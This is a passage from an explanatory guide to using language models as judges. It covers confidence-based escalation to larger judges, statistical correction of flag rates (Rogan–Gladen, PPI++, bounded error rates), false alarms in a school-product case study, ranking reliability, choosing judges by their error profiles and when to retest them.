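Larger judges seem to need separate prompts for each criterion less than small ones do. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their three language models both on one criterion at a time and on whole rubrics, and the comparison with the decision models was much the same. Separate prompts take more compute, because the judge has to read the output again for every criterion. A checklist also can't catch a flaw that isn't on it, as happened with the missed doses in HealthBench, so it makes sense to include one open question about any other serious error.

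### Sending uncertain cases to a larger judge

In a cascade, a small judge grades every output and sends the cases where its confidence is low to a stronger judge. An open-weight model provides a direct measure of confidence, the probability it assigns to its verdict.

Huang and colleagues used that probability to decide which of their trained judges' verdicts to send to GPT-4. The combination was about as accurate as GPT-4 alone on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, for half the GPT-4 fees.

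*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) gives a way to choose a confidence cut-off that guarantees a target level of agreement with people. The tester runs the judge on human-labelled outputs and looks for a confidence level above which it agrees with people often enough, allowing for chance. Suppose the target is 90% agreement. Among 400 verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.8, the judge agrees with people 91% of the time, but the margin of error is about 3 points, so the true figure could be 88%. Among the 300 verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, it agrees 94% of the time, with the same margin of error, so the tester can accept these verdicts and send the rest to a larger model or a person.

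A guarantee of this kind holds only while new outputs resemble the labelled ones. Like any agreement figure, it can also mislead when flaws are rare, because a judge that confidently passes everything can still meet the target. Setting separate cut-offs for "sound" and "flawed" verdicts avoids this if there are enough labelled flaws to set both.

Confident mistakes are a harder problem because they never reach the larger judge. Rao and Callison-Burch took 84 of Jev's most confident errors and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same items. The models had given the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), whereas about half would have matched if the errors had been independent. For the Decider, 87% matched, compared with an expected 48%, so escalating these cases would have changed little.

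The cascades saved money without adding much accuracy. A cascade that started with Jev matched the best language model for less than half its cost on seven of the nine test sets, and one that started with the Decider did so on six. Even with the cut-off chosen in hindsight, no cascade that escalated to these three models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. On the learner essays, confidence was almost useless because both decision models were wrong about as often when their confidence was high as when it was low.

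A small judge may gain more from escalation, because the gap between it and the larger judge is often wider. Claude Opus 4.6 was so far ahead of Qwen 3 8B on JudgeBench that almost any case sent from Qwen to Claude is more likely to get the right verdict. Whether escalation is worth the price depends on how well the small judge's confidence predicts its errors. A tester can check this by sorting labelled outputs by confidence and counting the errors in each part of the list. If the least confident third contains little more than a third of the errors, choosing cases by confidence is little better than choosing them at random.

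Disagreement within a panel is another possible signal for escalation. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of the items where they were unanimous, far more often than independent judges would have been, and the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the items where they disagreed. Sending every disputed item to a person would have exposed about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but the person would have had to read 681 of the 1,000 items. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, unanimous verdicts were right 99.1% of the time, but the judges were unanimous on only 27.8% of conversations. Escalating only the closest votes would reduce the reading but miss more errors.

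Escalating to a hosted model also sends it the hardest cases, which may be the most sensitive. If an organisation uses a small open judge for privacy, the second stage has to be a larger open model on its own machines or a member of its own staff.

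## Using an imperfect judge's verdicts

Once a team knows a judge's detection and false-alarm rates, whether and how it should use the verdicts depends on their purpose. To estimate how often a system fails, the team can use those rates to correct the share of outputs the judge flags, without knowing which verdicts are wrong. To rank systems, it can use a judge that is too strict or too lenient, as long as the bias is the same for every system. If it uses the verdicts to flag individual outputs, all of the judge's errors remain, because no correction can show which flags are false.

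### Estimating a failure rate

Rearranging the earlier formula for the rate that a judge measures (its flag rate) gives:

flag rate = false-alarm rate + (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × true rate

Subtracting the false-alarm rate from both sides and dividing then gives the correction:

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose judge B, with a detection rate of 0.40 and a false-alarm rate of 0.025, flags 10% of a new batch. The corrected rate is (0.10 − 0.025) / (0.40 − 0.025) = 0.075 / 0.375 = 0.20, so about 20% of the outputs are flawed. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

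The first equation can also set a limit in advance, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does. If a team will release a product only when fewer than 5% of its outputs are flawed, judge B should flag fewer than 0.025 + 0.375 × 0.05 = 4.4% of them. The team should set the limit somewhat lower to allow for chance.

The correction is only as good as the two rates, which come from a limited number of human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a confidence interval that allows for this. Without its small adjustments for small samples, the margin of error is:

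margin = 1.96 × √(a + b + c) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

- a = flag rate × (1 − flag rate) / number of outputs judged
- b = (1 − true rate)² × false-alarm rate × (1 − false-alarm rate) / number of sound outputs labelled
- c = true rate² × detection rate × (1 − detection rate) / number of flawed outputs labelled

If judge B's rates come from 40 flawed and 160 sound outputs and the new batch has 10,000 outputs, the margin is about 10 points, so the true rate could be from 10% to 30%. For judge A, with rates of 0.80 and 0.05, the margin is about 5 points. Judging more outputs would barely narrow these margins, since nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

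A team in this position may not need the judge. If the 200 labelled outputs were a random sample of the batch, the human labels alone would put the share of flawed outputs at 20%, plus or minus 5.5 points. Adding judge A barely improves that estimate, and adding judge B makes it worse. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a formula for when a judge is worth using. A judge that is equally accurate on flawed and sound outputs must be right more than about 85% of the time in the best case, when half of the outputs are flawed. The same formula gives about 96% when only 5% are flawed. None of the seven judges tested on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on pairs of chatbot answers, met the condition, but GPT-4.1 mini met it on an easier benchmark.

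The correction is more useful when the labels already exist. A team can measure the two rates once and apply them to a new batch every week, even if the share of flawed outputs changes. This works only if the two rates stay the same.

### When the correction goes wrong

The formula divides by the gap between the two rates, so a small gap magnifies every error. If the flag rate is off by one point, the corrected rate is off by 1.3 points for judge A, 2.7 points for judge B, and 20 points for a judge with rates of 0.15 and 0.10. If the two rates are equal, the judge flags the same share of outputs no matter how many are flawed, and no formula can recover the true rate.

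The estimate can be negative. If judge B flags only 2% of a batch, the formula gives −1.3%. Almost nothing in the batch may be flawed, or the judge's false-alarm rate may have fallen since the test.

A change in the judge's detection or false-alarm rate biases the estimate without any such warning. If judge B's false-alarm rate is 5% in use instead of 2.5%, a flag rate of 10% means that 14% of outputs are flawed, not 20%. When flaws are rare, an accurate false-alarm rate matters more than an accurate detection rate. With 5% of outputs flawed, an error in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in the detection rate.

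A judge's detection and false-alarm rates can also differ between two systems it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Measured against those answers, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the gap between the detection and false-alarm rates was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

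| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with one pair of rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Human labels adjusted by the judge | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction gave a falsely precise estimate that was further from the truth than the raw verdicts. Using separate rates removed the false precision, but the interval was then too wide to be useful.

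The last row uses PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference. It starts with the failure rate people found in a sample of the system's own outputs, then adds part of the difference between the judge's flag rate on all the outputs and on that sample. Suppose people found 20% of a sample flawed, and judge B flagged 10% of the sample and 12% of the whole batch. PPI++ would add about two thirds of the two-point difference, giving 21.3%, while the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 25.3%. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse, which limits the harm a poor judge can do.

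PPI++ needs fresh labels for every system, though, and the labelled sample has to resemble the batch. If the batch contains more flaws than the sample, 25.3% may be closer to the truth. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

A shared correction can mislead even when the rates look similar. In mathematics, the two models were 0.3 points apart and Fiedler found no clear difference in the judges' rates. The shared correction still put Gemma 6 or 9 points behind, depending on the judge, with intervals that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting both rates for each system, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when the rates are poor or differ, instead of trying estimators until one gives a clear answer.

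### Putting limits on the judge's error rates

When labels are scarce, an estimation method can settle on error rates that the judge is unlikely to have. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* by considering only plausible values for the judge's detection and false-alarm rates. Within those limits, their method finds the failure rate, detection rate and false-alarm rate that together best explain both the human labels and the much larger set of verdicts without labels. By default, the limits are the ranges that have a 75% chance of containing the judge's true rates, given the labels. For judge B, which caught 16 of 40 flaws, the detection rate would have to lie between about 0.32 and 0.49.

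They tested the method on toxic comments, with the small open Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, and on unsafe chatbot replies, with Llama 3.3 70B. On both, the average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with PPI++ and a similar method. A second version groups the outputs by the judge's confidence and makes a separate estimate for each group, since a judge is usually more reliable when it is confident. It reduced the squared error by up to 23% on the comments and by slightly more than 30% on the replies, with the largest gains when there were the fewest labels.

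These gains are modest. A 9% cut in squared error makes the typical error only about 5% smaller, roughly what a team would get from 10% more labels. A 30% cut is equivalent to about 40% more labels, which could matter when a doctor or lawyer has to write them. The limits introduce some bias if the true rates fall outside them. More data will not remove that bias if the limits are fixed, but limits calculated from the labels adjust as labels accumulate.

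### Flagging single outputs

Fewer than half of judge A's flags are correct when 5% of outputs are flawed. The table shows its results on 1,000 outputs, 50 of them flawed, and how those results would change if one of its two rates improved.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flaws caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| 1.00 | 0.05 | 50 | 48 | 51% |
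| 0.80 | 0.01 | 40 | 10 | 81% |

Even perfect detection barely changes the last column, because nearly all the outputs are sound and every false alarm comes from a sound output. A team whose reviewers are swamped should therefore reduce false alarms first. But a judge whose flags are correct 46% of the time can still save a lot of work. To find 40 flaws, reviewers read 88 flagged outputs, compared with about 800 if they picked outputs at random.

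*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a much worse case at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. Each of the company's judges looks for one kind of failure, such as flattery or factual errors, and passes its flags to analysts, who decide whether the product needs changing. A second model re-examined 140,000 flags from six months of use and failed to confirm 94% of them.

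The team made three changes. First, the same judge now grades each output up to five times, stopping at the first pass, and the output reaches the analysts' main queue only if every run fails it. If judge A's runs were independent, requiring three fails would cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.01%, but would also cut its detection rate from 80% to 51%. In practice both effects are smaller, because repeated runs usually agree with one another far more often than independent runs would.

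Second, the team picked a model for each kind of failure, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 for most questions of tone and teaching and GPT-5.4 for mathematics. Third, it rewrote many of the grading prompts so that only clear and serious failures count. Under the old prompt for flattery, any reply with three phrases of excessive praise close together failed, including warm replies that also gave the student specific corrections. Under the new prompt, three such phrases are not enough by themselves to fail a reply.

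On 2,482 artificial test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while correct flags rose from 24 to 43. The share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. To check that the judges had not just become lenient, Rohlfs and colleagues also ran them on 570 severe failures written for the purpose. Before the changes, one judge had caught only 73% of the cases meant for it, but afterwards every judge caught all of its cases.

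The improvement is real but uneven. Of the 43 correct flags, 30 came from the two judges that look for cut-off or malformed replies. The other judges raised 58 flags, of which only 13 (22%) were correct. The judge for incomplete answers raised 20 flags, all of them false.

The team had also tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases, so the figures would probably be worse on new ones. People checked all 88 of the later flags by hand, while fixed rules settled some of the earlier ones. The study can't show which of the three changes helped most, or how many moderate failures the judges now miss. Rohlfs and colleagues accept the risk of missing moderate failures because the flags only guide product changes and other safeguards protect students in real time. They say the same setup would be wrong for front-line moderation.

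A judge's apparent false alarms may be correct, so they are worth checking before tightening the judge. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, reviewers examined 25 answers that a judge had flagged even though the answers avoided the planted error. None was a clear false alarm. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, real error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear.

### Ranking systems that are close

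Researchers often defend a judge by showing that it ranks systems in much the same order as people do. Many measure this agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.87 means that about 93% of pairs are in the same order, and a tau of 0.20 means about 60%.

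Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, argue that such figures come from comparisons that are too easy. They studied AlpacaEval, a popular test in which a judge compares each system's answers with those of one fixed model and reports how often the system wins. In the version that corrects for length, tau with Chatbot Arena's ranking was 0.869 over all the systems, but 0.196 for pairs whose AlpacaEval scores were less than 2 points apart. Researchers often report gains of about 2 points as progress.

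Some of this drop is unavoidable. Systems that are close on AlpacaEval are often close in people's votes too, so the human order is uncertain. But a team deciding whether its new version beats the old one is usually comparing two systems that close, and a judge's high correlation over a whole leaderboard is weak evidence that it can tell which of them is better. The systems in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

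In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five newer judges decide 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems. Tau between the judge's ranking and the human ranking was 0.89 for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.67 for both of the larger Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna. A team trying to predict Chatbot Arena votes therefore can't assume that a stronger model will do it better. These results don't show that Haiku is the better judge of quality, since the votes record what visitors to one website liked.

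Adding verdicts doesn't help if the judge tends to favor the wrong system. On 23 pairs of systems where the human votes gave a clear winner, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably picked the same winner within 25 verdicts on all but one pair. Luna failed to do so on 16 pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts.

Checking one judge against another catches only some errors. Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right on 22 of the 23 pairs, but both were wrong on the same one, so comparing them did not reveal the error. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on seven. Keeping only the conclusions that Haiku shared removed most of Luna's errors. Seven of the eight remaining conclusions were correct, but the other 15 pairs were left undecided. A team with no human votes could not tell which of these situations it was in.

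If a ranking must rest on a judge, reporting groups of systems with similar scores is more honest than reporting a strict order. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to grade 13 models on 413 legal research questions. Only two of the 12 pairs of neighbours in the ranking differed by more than chance could explain.

### Choosing a judge by its errors

Drozdov and colleagues also show why the judge with the highest kappa is not always the right choice. Before grading the models, they tested three candidate judges on 341 items. Each item was a single requirement that a legal answer either met or did not. Three lawyers graded the same items, and their majority verdict served as the label.

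| Judge | Kappa | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.715 | 5.6% | 7.0% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.726 | 2.9% | 9.7% | 61.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.708 | 3.2% | 10.3% | 60.7% |
| Majority of lawyers | – | – | – | 67.7% |

They chose GPT-5.4, although Gemini's kappa was slightly higher. An answer in their benchmark counts as correct only if it meets every requirement, about nine on average, so a judge that is too strict on single requirements can fail many good answers. GPT-5.4 wrongly failed about 10% of the requirements that the lawyers passed, and Gemini about 14%. If those errors were independent, GPT-5.4 would pass 37% of fully correct answers with nine requirements, and Gemini 25%. Real errors cluster in certain answers, so the judges wrongly fail far fewer answers than this. GPT-5.4 matched the lawyers on 86.7% of whole answers.

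For other purposes, Gemini might be the better choice. The paper calls its two error columns rates, but they are shares of all 341 items. Dividing them by the number of items that the lawyers failed or passed gives a detection rate of about 83% and a false-alarm rate of 10% for GPT-5.4, compared with 91% and 14% for Gemini. Collot and colleagues recommend a wide gap between these two rates for comparing systems, and Gemini's gap is wider. Gemini would also suit a law firm that wants to catch as many missing points as possible. The samples are small, however, as the 341 items come from only 15 questions.

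GPT-5.4's wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out only because the lawyers passed about two thirds of the items. A judge with the same error rates would pass about 46% of items for a weaker model that met 40% of its requirements, and about 82% for a model that met 90%. A judge picked for balanced errors will overstate the scores of weak systems and understate those of strong ones, so a team that grades a wide range of systems should still correct the totals.

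### When to test again

A team should retest its judge after an upgrade or a change to the grading prompt. At MagicSchool, a supplier's upgrade to the judge cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in one day, and the team had to investigate to find out that the products had not changed. Retesting takes little work because the new judge can grade outputs that people have already labelled. A team that uses a hosted judge should also retest on a schedule, in case the supplier doesn't announce a change.

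Testing a new system takes more work, because people have to label some of its outputs. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that a judge's calibration can fail for a new system even when the questions are identical, since the system may write longer answers or use a style the judge favours. The paper checks for this by comparing people's labels on a sample of the new outputs with the values predicted from the judge's scores. If the average difference isn't close to zero, the team should recalibrate the judge or stop reporting absolute levels for that system.

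Each new task and each new kind of flaw needs its own labelled outputs. In the medical tests by Farrow and colleagues, the judge lowered the score for about 60% of wrong treatments but only 16% of wrong thresholds. If a product made the two errors equally often, the judge's overall detection rate would be 38%. If its developers then fixed the wrong treatments, the rate would fall to 16%, even though the judge had not changed. A team still using 38% in the correction would underestimate the number of flawed outputs.

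Better judges also keep appearing. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* warns that a chosen judge can go out of date within months, and recommends investing in a repeatable procedure rather than in one model. A team that keeps the labelled outputs, the prompts and the rule for choosing a judge can test a new candidate in an afternoon. People should also keep reading a random sample of the outputs that the judge passes, because checking only the flagged ones would miss any kind of flaw that the judge never flags.
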